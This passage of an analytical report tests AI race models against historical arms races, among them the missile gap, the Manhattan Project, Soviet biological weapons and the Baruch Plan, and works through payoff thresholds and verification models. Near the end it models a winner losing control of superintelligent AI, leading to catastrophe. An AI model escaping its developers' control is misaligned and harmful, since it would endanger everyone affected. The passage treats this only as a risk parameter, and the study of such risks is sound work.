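A case that matches poorly on one column can still test a claim that does not depend on the assumption in that column. For each case, the next table lists a finding that would count against a particular model.

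| Case | Finding | Model it would embarrass |
|---|---|---|
| Naval race | Each government knew that the other would match its ships promptly, and kept building anyway | The repeated RAND game |
| Atomic bomb | The leading program learned that its rival had dropped out, and did not slow down | The coordination game |
| Missile gap | A program that believed its rival was close kept all its precautions | The model of Armstrong and colleagues |
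| Biological weapons | A government gave up a weapon that it valued because of the danger to everyone | *Strategic Preemption* |
| Anti-ballistic missiles | Both governments gave up defenses that each expected to give it an advantage | The one-shot prisoner's dilemma |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories in fierce competition all paused | The model of Armstrong and colleagues |
| Technologies never pursued | Both rivals saw an advantage in going first, and neither did | The one-shot prisoner's dilemma |

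Some of these findings would count more strongly against the models than others. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the repeated RAND game too, so the naval race could not contradict that model. It could only weaken the hope that rivals will hold back once they can see each other clearly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that don't care who wins take full precautions, however many there are. The pause in recombinant DNA research, in which scientists stopped some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, would therefore count against that model only if the laboratories minded losing to one another.

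In the missile gap episode, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and later discovered that it was not. Their beliefs changed much more than the actual balance did, so researchers can look for the effect of beliefs separately from the effect of the balance itself.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against incoming missiles, is harder to interpret. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents it as a way for the Nixon administration to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. If so, the treaty is poor evidence that two rivals gave up an advantage for the common good, because the Americans partly hoped to gain one.

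Geddes's warning is the reason for the last row, which is the hardest to fill because governments keep far fewer records of ideas they never took up than of weapons they build. Bans on weapons that nobody had yet deployed are one possible source of cases. In a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, gives blinding lasers as an example. He says such bans can be easier to agree on because nobody yet knows how useful the weapon would be. But that also makes them weaker tests, since in all of the models a government that sees little value in being first has no reason to race.

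### Have major powers ever held back?

If major powers had never restrained a valuable weapon, that would be a simple argument for models that predict racing. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) make a slightly weaker claim in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They argue that there is no clear historical case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful weapon without having a ready military substitute for it.

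Each qualification excludes a familiar case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 doesn't count because nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and British analysts had said germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beside the hydrogen bomb. The convention also had no verification, and the Soviet Union broke it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but it limited deployment rather than development, and the superpowers had already largely lost interest in doing so. The ABM Treaty restricted defenses that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States left it once such defenses began to look workable.

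The distinction between development and deployment is sensible. A secret research program is harder to spot than a deployed weapon, and a country that discovers a rival's program late may take years to catch up. The distinction also excludes cases of restraint in using a weapon, such as Germany's and Britain's decisions not to use poison gas against each other in the Second World War.

The requirement that the weapon be powerful is harder to apply. If we judge a weapon's value by whether governments gave it up, no case can count against the claim. The British assessment of germ warfare avoids this circularity because officials wrote it for their own planning. The evidence on missile defense is weaker because Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on a historian's judgment from 2022, and the American withdrawal has other possible explanations, including the end of the Soviet Union.

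The word "substitute" causes a similar problem. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the number, total tonnage and gun size of the great powers' largest warships, which were among the most powerful weapons of the 1920s. They held down competition in these ships until the mid-1930s. A defender of the claim could answer that the powers kept building aircraft and other weapons, or that the treaties limited numbers rather than a new technology. Both replies are fair, but a major power nearly always has some other weapon it can build. If any such weapon counts as a substitute, the claim excludes almost every case.

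We also need to know how many chances major powers had to restrain a technology. If only five technologies have been powerful, dangerous and without a substitute, and major powers restrained none of them, the true rate of restraint could still be as high as 45 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). With 20 such technologies, the upper end would be 14 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century. Their list shows that agreements were rare, but it doesn't count the occasions when governments had something worth agreeing about.

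### Why verified limits are rare

A lack of agreements would not show that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a situation in which both sides would gain from a deal but can't make one, because inspectors who can tell whether a country is arming may also learn how to attack it.

In the model, country B can try to arm, and country A wants to stop it. Each period A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action, such as starting a war or an arms race. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm in return for a better share. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites, the deal works when

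δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Success gives B a payoff of W, compared with V if the deal collapses. On the left, S is everything the deal saves by avoiding conflict, which A can use to reward B. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails but A detects it, which happens with probability τ. δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one.

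Suppose the dispute is worth 1 per period and δ is 0.99, so it is worth 100 in all. Without a deal, a conflict gives A 60 and B 30 and wastes the remaining 10. B would get 80 if it managed to arm. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds 3 percent of the time. B's temptation is then about 1.3, and a deal works if A detects at least 10 percent of failed attempts in each period.

If A's spies would catch only 5 percent, B has to admit inspectors. Suppose the inspectors would catch 50 percent, but would also learn things that raise A's payoff from a conflict to 65 and lower B's to 26. B could get about 31 by throwing the inspectors out and arming. A deal still works because 65 and 31 add up to less than 100, so both sides can do better by keeping it. If the inspectors' knowledge would instead raise A's payoff to 75, the two sides would need 106 between them, and no division of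 100 could satisfy both.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that little arming can happen within one period. If an attempt in the example succeeded 30 percent of the time, B's temptation would be about 14.7, but B would lose only 9.9 even if detection were certain, so no deal would be possible. Their result therefore does not apply to a weapon that a country could finish before its rival had time to react.

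They tested the model on Iraq's weapons programs after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose these cases for their differences in period, weapons and type of country. The cases also include both agreements and failures, so they address Geddes's warning better than a list of famous arms races would.

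Comparisons within each setting are the most useful. Between the world wars, the powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in plain view. They made no agreement on armies or air forces, whose strength depended on conscripts and on civilian factories that could switch to military work. In the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

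Coe and Vaynman's documents don't always match the mechanism in the model. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would show how empty its arsenals were. But officials feared losing the confidence of France, an ally Britain had promised to defend, whereas the model is about an opponent learning how to win.

Iraq fits better in one respect. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him personally, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. But the model assumes that each side understands how inspections would harm the other. American officials mostly didn't, and many took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide.

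The most informative case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it proposed regular access to only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides agreed to inspections roughly like these.

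Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power between the two rounds could also explain this success. A leader who wanted an agreement for other reasons might well have decided that inspections were harmless. Vaynman has since written that uncertainty from leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

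Even so, the INF talks suggest a way to tell these models apart in other cases. Less intrusive inspections would not change a government's decision in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in Coe and Vaynman's model, a government would want the deal as soon as the inspections stopped threatening its secrets. Researchers can look for negotiations in which someone offered less intrusive inspections, and read what each government wrote about the offer before replying.

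## Whether states in past weapons races behaved as the race models assume

In most AI race models, a country speeds up at least partly because it expects its rival to compete. Fear of a rival helped start or justify most of the five weapons programs and negotiations examined here. But leaders were often wrong about what the rival was doing, and programs seldom slowed when better information arrived. The moments when it arrived are the most useful evidence, because proof of a rival's restraint should change a government's decision in a coordination game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

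### The atomic bomb and a rival that dropped out

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had helped write it. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years, so he was not eager for anyone to have the weapon. He pressed for an American program because German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and the race mechanism explains this behavior well.

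In June 1942, German leaders decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labor and raw materials. Trust that the Allies would hold back does not explain this decision. In the RAND game, a country gains from haste only if haste improves its chance of winning a valuable prize, and German leaders thought they had almost no chance of winning this one in time. The game gives both countries the same payoffs and beliefs, so it can't represent a race in which only one side thinks the prize is within reach.

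If the Manhattan Project had been a coordination game with Germany, it should have slowed down when Germany turned out to have no serious bomb program. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned this in late 1944 and resigned. By his account, the other scientists had the same information, but none of them left for that reason. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

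However, the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan, and a bomb is useful against an enemy that has none. Some officials were also thinking about future rivals. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a September 1944 memo in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the wartime research, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. The war with Japan would have been reason enough to finish the bomb, so the failure to slow down is only weak evidence against the coordination game.

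Individual scientists may have responded to the rival more than states did. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail, but he was speaking in hindsight and had not worked on the project. Rotblat is a more convincing example of someone whose choice depended on the rival, because he acted at the time and at some personal sacrifice. But he was one person, and scientists did not decide whether the project continued.

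Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the bomb as an example of a program that put speed before safety. Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the Americans went ahead with their first test in July 1945 although some scientists were still uneasy. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about German progress. But the scientists had calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of losing to Germany can't explain the risks the Americans took that July.

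### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the official American forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

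| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecasters took continued tests of the first Soviet missile as a sign that Moscow would deploy it widely. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also boasted of mass production, and a June 1959 CIA paper accepted his claim as fact.

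Some evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build missiles. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 missile tests in the months before July 1959. By late August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range itself. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

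Race models usually treat a government's belief about its rival as a single number. In Washington, each agency had its own forecast, which tended to match its interests. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a large missile program, usually forecast the biggest threat, and the Army and Navy forecast the smallest. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. In the models, belief in a missile gap leads a state to build missiles, but wanting missiles may also have made officials more inclined to believe in the gap.

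Self-interest can't explain the whole error, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its estimates were also far too high. Some analysts were clearly sincere. Daniel Ellsberg, who then worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that he had not joined its generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

From August 1960 satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. The revised estimate of September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still believed in about 50. The Americans are often said to have discovered then that there were only four Soviet missiles, but that figure comes from later analysis. The revision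 was still a large change. Another document published by the State Department shows that, shortly before it, American agencies' figures for mid-1961 ran from "a few" to 125.

The September estimate explained this by suggesting that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to concentrate on a smaller model. On this account, they were still in the race but had skipped a generation of missiles. Analysts expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, close to the true figure of 91, and believed that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. The United States was therefore racing almost alone in long-range missiles between 1958 and 1961, but not afterwards.

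The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and kept building. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' count, it had more than 1,000 by 1965. President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and according to the National Park Service he backed the new Minuteman missile and continued ICBM development once in office. This buildup fits a prisoner's dilemma, but a government in a coordination game would also have kept building if it believed the September estimate, because the new intelligence showed only that the Soviet Union was late, not that it intended to hold back.

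Another explanation doesn't involve a race. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, an article from the start of Kennedy's presidency, argued that a country that would not strike first needed a force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, and that if it had one, the other side's lead in missiles was insignificant. On this view, the right number of American missiles depends on how many would survive, and being first has no special value. This explains why the United States might want many well-protected missiles regardless of how many the Soviet Union had, but not why it needed a thousand rather than a few hundred.

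### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. One reason was that Soviet officials believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety partly because they feared the United States might catch up.

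If that was the real reason, the Soviet Union was stuck in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game, racing only because it thought its rival was racing too. But that belief would have had to be strong. With the earlier illustrative numbers and a shared harm of 120, which is plausible for germs that can infect anyone, a government should accelerate only if it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that its rival is holding back. So Soviet leaders either were almost certain that Nixon was lying or did not give the shared danger much weight.

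A less flattering explanation is that the managers of the program's large network of laboratories and institutes had strong reason to say that the Americans were cheating. Few people could challenge them, because much of the work took place in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. Scientists who later described the program also had a motive to say that they had only been keeping up. If Moscow had wanted to stop once the Americans did, it would have had good reason to look for ways to check whether they had. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and Moscow did not insist on any. This is only weak evidence that it did not want to know, because it usually resisted foreign inspectors for other reasons too.

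The one-shot RAND game rules out one country racing while an equally placed rival knowingly holds back. The American decision to stop does not clearly contradict this, because the United States did not know the scale of the Soviet program. It also had less to lose by stopping, because it could rely on nuclear weapons instead.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The accident supports one of the RAND game's less obvious assumptions, that haste can cause harm even if the hasty side never wins. The United States had no biological weapons program by then, so if haste contributed to the accident, the Soviets were rushing to beat a rival program that did not exist.

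### Battleships built in the open

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 involved far less guesswork. Germany published its building plans in navy laws from 1898, the British parliament debated its program every year, and battleships took years to build in yards that foreigners could observe. In the repeated version of the RAND game, rivals can sustain restraint because each promptly sees when the other speeds up. Britain and Germany kept building even though each could see the other's progress quite well.

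States in past weapons races were not perfectly informed. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule, and Britain ordered eight large battleships instead of the four it had first planned. The fear was exaggerated. The scare sped up the naval race, but the race had begun several years earlier, so this misinformation cannot have caused it.

Unequal stakes are a better explanation. Britain was an island that imported much of its food, so a stronger German fleet threatened its survival, whereas Germany relied mainly on its army. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, said in 1912 that the German fleet was more of a luxury. As an earlier section showed, a country that values first place highly enough will accelerate whatever its rival does. Britain behaved like such a country. Churchill announced the same year that it would build two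 ships for every one Germany added to its existing plans.

Germany seems to have wanted the fleet partly as a bargaining tool. Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the program, hoped that Britain would make concessions rather than risk its navy in a war. When the British minister Richard Haldane visited Berlin in 1912, the Germans asked Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for slower German shipbuilding. So Germany wanted a concession in another area of policy, beyond the assurance that would be enough in a coordination game, and Britain would not give it. Soon afterward Germany turned its attention to its army and in practice accepted that it would remain behind at sea.

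The episode is a poor test of whether shared danger restrains a race, but a better one of whether seeing each other's progress is enough to stop it. Its lesson for advocates of verification is that two countries may know each other's progress and still race if one is determined to win and the other wants something else in exchange for stopping.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it negotiated with the Soviet Union over giving them up. An American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American offer, adding swift punishment for violators that the Soviet Union could not veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their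 bombs within three months and that each government punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This makes the case difficult to model, since removing any one cause would probably not have saved the talks.

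The 1946 negotiations over international control of atomic weapons seem closer to what game theorists call deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock, both sides prefer an arms race to any treaty the other would sign, so better verification or more trust doesn't help. A prisoner's dilemma would require that both sides preferred international control to an arms race and failed to get it because each feared being cheated, and there is little evidence that they had that preference. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to any deal more generous than their own, because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946, each government was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

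Distrust still mattered. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to allow a survey of its uranium and other resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its raw materials, and that the plan required it to give up both first. Inspections might also have revealed targets for American bombers. Coe and Vaynman's model describes this obstacle, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

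Secrecy affected the talks mainly by distorting what Americans believed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said after November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. Groves was counting on a secret Allied effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so people outside his circle couldn't check his reasoning, and secrecy rules kept better-informed scientists such as Bush and Conant from contesting it effectively. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying turned the public and many officials against sharing anything.

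American leaders were content with deadlock partly because they expected a long monopoly, and they expected it partly because secrecy protected Groves's estimate from criticism. With a better estimate they might have preferred control to a race, and the prisoner's dilemma would then have described their side better. Stalin's preferences would probably not have changed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement, but they warn that they have only one case and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

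The American government also did not act like a single player. Truman appointed Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Secretary of State James Byrnes had set up the original committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. A model with one American decision-maker can't explain why the official offer became tougher between March and June.

### Does knowing more about a rival make a race more dangerous?

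Armstrong and colleagues' model is usually cited for the claim that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and the missile gap is the usual counterexample. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model could account for both, because in it better information can either raise or lower the danger. Two states that learn they are nearly level cut back on safety because a small advantage could decide the race, while two that learn they are far apart have less reason to do so.

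The example below uses the simplest version of the model, in which the state with the better score always wins. Enmity is set at 0.9, and the state in the example has a capability of 0.72.

| What the state knows about its rival | Share of full precautions it takes |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range of possible capabilities | 38% |
| The rival is at 0.67, just behind | 6% |
| The rival is at 0.12, far behind | 67% |

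Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness, the parameter *m* from the first section that sets how reliably the leading state wins. Suppose two states are level and one reduces its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 88 percent if *m* is 20, but only to 55 percent if *m* is 2, which is hardly worth the extra risk. Level rivals who can see each other therefore become much more careful as *m* falls and luck matters more. When capabilities are private, the weaker states cause most of the danger, and they respond much less to a fall in *m*, so public information becomes the safer condition once *m* is low enough.

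Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rose during the work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, spending was rising, and the work was secret. This fits the model, but the war could also explain it, and more simply. The war began in Europe in 1939 and reached the United States in 1941, and governments at war keep secrets and spend heavily on weapons whether or not they understand the science. Secrecy and spending also don't show that anyone took less care.

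The model fits the missile gap less well than Emery-Xu and colleagues claim. They treat the United States as a state that cut corners because it privately knew its capability was low, but American capability was high. The Americans were wrong about Soviet capability, and the model doesn't allow for that kind of mistake. It assumes that a state that can't see its rival's capability still knows how likely each possible level is. As evidence of risk-taking, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the number of missiles the United States built, but the model is about precautions. To test the model on this case, historians would need the missile programs' safety records.

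Still, the table suggests how to extend the model to mistaken beliefs. A state that is convinced its rival is at 0.67, when the rival is really at 0.12, takes 6 percent of full precautions instead of 67 percent. On this reading, intelligence that corrects the mistake makes the race much safer, but intelligence that corrects the opposite mistake, when a state thinks a close rival is far behind, makes the race more dangerous.

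Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force but underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb and on satellites. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 surprised most American planners and spurred them to develop the hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1952. In that case, better information sped up the race, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. These cases can't show which kind of error is more common, because famous mistakes are a biased sample.

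Players in both models cannot attack each other, so the models leave out the danger that information about a rival's progress will prompt an attack. Several American generals and writers in the late 1940s wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give many reasons why the United States did not, including war-weariness and a shortage of bombs (it had only 13 at the end of 1947). But they think credible news of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for war. Groves's complacency may therefore have helped to keep the peace, although it also weakened support for international control.

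Revealing a large gap may not make the weaker side more cautious either. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' classification, a laggard publicly known to be far behind should take few risks, as with the many countries that have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to correct the missile balance and how much to protect Cuba, but to the extent that he was trying to catch up, he did so in a very dangerous way.

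Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, as at Sverdlovsk. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because some of the benefit goes to a rival that may win. If winner and loser contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows any state's capability, each state takes only 55 percent of the precautions it would take if safety depended only on the winner (provided that it was not already taking every precaution). This is another reason to check whether losers caused accidents in past programs.

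### Was it reasonable to race against a rival that wasn't racing?

Szilard and the missile planners could fairly answer that they had to act on what they knew. In 1939 a German bomb was a real possibility, and its consequences would have been terrible. The stakes also looked very high in 1960. According to that year's State Department *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Soviet Union would be able to cripple most American bomber bases in one salvo by about mid-1961 under the Air Force's version of the Soviet program, or by the end of 1961 under the CIA's preferred version.

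The RAND game supports this defense up to a point. In the table, the payoffs are the same as before, and a government can't tell whether its rival is racing. The last column gives the government's expected payoff if it could find out before choosing.

| Shared harm | Chance that the rival is holding back | Accelerate | Hold back | Find out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 62.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
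| 24 | 40% | 50.8 | 48.4 | 55.6 |

Accelerating has the higher expected payoff in both rows, even the first, where the rival is probably not racing. So a government that races when its rival does not has not necessarily made a bad decision. But learning first whether the rival is racing is better still, and that information is worth more when the shared harm is larger.

By that standard, the American record was uneven. The United States built the spy planes and satellites that eventually settled whether there was a missile gap. Yet in early 1960, according to Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's intelligence directorate had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts trying to locate Soviet ICBMs. The official who reported this doubted that doubling or tripling their number would help much in the next year or two, because the main problem was a lack of photographs. In the late 1940s, many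 policymakers had been so sure of the American lead that they opposed a system for detecting Soviet atomic tests.

The table also assumes that the rival's choice is already fixed, which was not true of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart one. The risk of provoking a race can reverse the advice. In the first row, the government does better to hold back if there is more than about a 42 percent chance that accelerating will cause an inactive rival to accelerate too.

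## Whether the parameters of AI race models can be given values

The payoffs used so far for the RAND game are invented, because Abraham and colleagues do not assign numbers to their parameters. They cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but the game requires the difference between what a country gets by coming first and by coming second. Some models from 2026 do use numbers, and one has figures for how fast companies will race and how likely a catastrophe is.

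That model gets its numbers by calibration, which means choosing parameter values so that a model matches known facts or outside estimates. Unlike structural estimation, calibration doesn't need data on many cases, and it turns a claim such as "competition speeds up research" into a number that people can dispute. But it can't show that a model is right, because a calibrated model matches its targets by design.

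### How sensitive the RAND threshold is

A sensitivity analysis tests whether changing the parameters changes the conclusion. The RAND game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below (0.5 − x)(A − B), where x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating rival and A − B is the gap between first and second prize. The table gives this threshold for several parameter values.

| x | Gap of 30 | Gap of 60 | Gap of 90 |
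|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

With a gap of 60, raising x from 0.2 to 0.45 lowers the threshold from 18 to 3, so a harm of 10 produces a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when x is one third, and nobody knows whether a cautious United States would have a 30 or a 36 percent chance of beating an accelerating China.

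Past races would not narrow this down much. If the more cautious side had come first in three of ten comparable races, the 95 percent confidence interval for x would run from 7 to 65 percent. With a gap of 60, the threshold could be anywhere from zero to 26.

Since x can't be negative, the threshold is at most half the gap between the prizes. If the harm is larger than that, the one-shot game is a coordination game whatever the value of x, so there is no need to estimate x. There is also no need to express a catastrophe in dollars, because only the size of the harm relative to the gap matters.

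The harm is an average weighted by probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing 100 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 both count as 10. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about the game if they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

### How bad a catastrophe is, and for whom

An argument from August 2026 that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma makes that judgment explicit. Two countries each choose whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one builds it, that country wins, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of the AI with probability p, in which case both countries suffer a catastrophe worth D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W.

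If the rival pauses, a country gets 0 by pausing and (1 − p)W − p|D| by building, so pausing is better when p is above W / (W + |D|). This threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows one country's payoffs when W is 1 and D is −9.

| Choices | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build while the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
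| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a coordination game. On this argument, a ratio of nine is conservative because a catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably human extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

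The payoff from losing the race does not appear in the threshold, so the harm of losing, which people who want to race often stress, can't by itself turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does affect how much the two countries have to trust each other. With p at 20 percent, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that figure rises to 62 percent.

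A more serious difficulty is that the ratio of D to W depends on who is judging. For humanity as a whole, extinction may well be 99 times as bad as one country's victory is good. But a leader who cares mainly about staying in power, or who hopes that advanced AI will greatly extend his own life, might consider a catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good, which would put his threshold at 33 percent.

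One such leader is enough to start a race. Suppose two governments agree that p is 10 percent, but one uses a ratio of 99 and the other a ratio of 2. The first would pause if the second did. The second would get 0.7 by building while the first pauses, so it builds. The first then builds too, because in this game building is always better against a rival that builds.

In other papers, the assumption about what states care about determines the type of game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states put survival first and concludes that the race is a "trust dilemma", which is much the same as a coordination game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out catastrophe, so a side can only lose security by slowing down, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

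### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. The highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the leading firm goes above that level, both firms face a hazard rate λ, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would end their profits, given that none has happened yet. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

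The hazard can increase as the leader gets further above the safe level, but the results are easiest to see with a constant hazard, λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β and they face the hazard. If both stay exactly at the safe level, they face no hazard, but their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing together is therefore more profitable if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and the firms then can't sustain a safe pace.

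If a leader's rival is racing to catch up, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by slowing to the safe pace, but avoids the hazard while it stays at that pace. It is willing to slow down if λ is above (1 − g)α, and universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium. Between this cutoff and the previous one, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Fudenberg and Koh draw their figures with α = 2, β = 1, and g at either 0.5 or 0.9, values they chose for illustration. The table applies these values to the constant hazard.

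| Speed of safety progress (g) | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing, but not universal racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1 | λ above 1 |
| 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.3 means a 26 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing. The firms race if g is 0.5 and can hold back if g is 0.9. Nobody has a scale for comparing progress in safety research with progress in AI, so nobody can say which row is closer to the truth.

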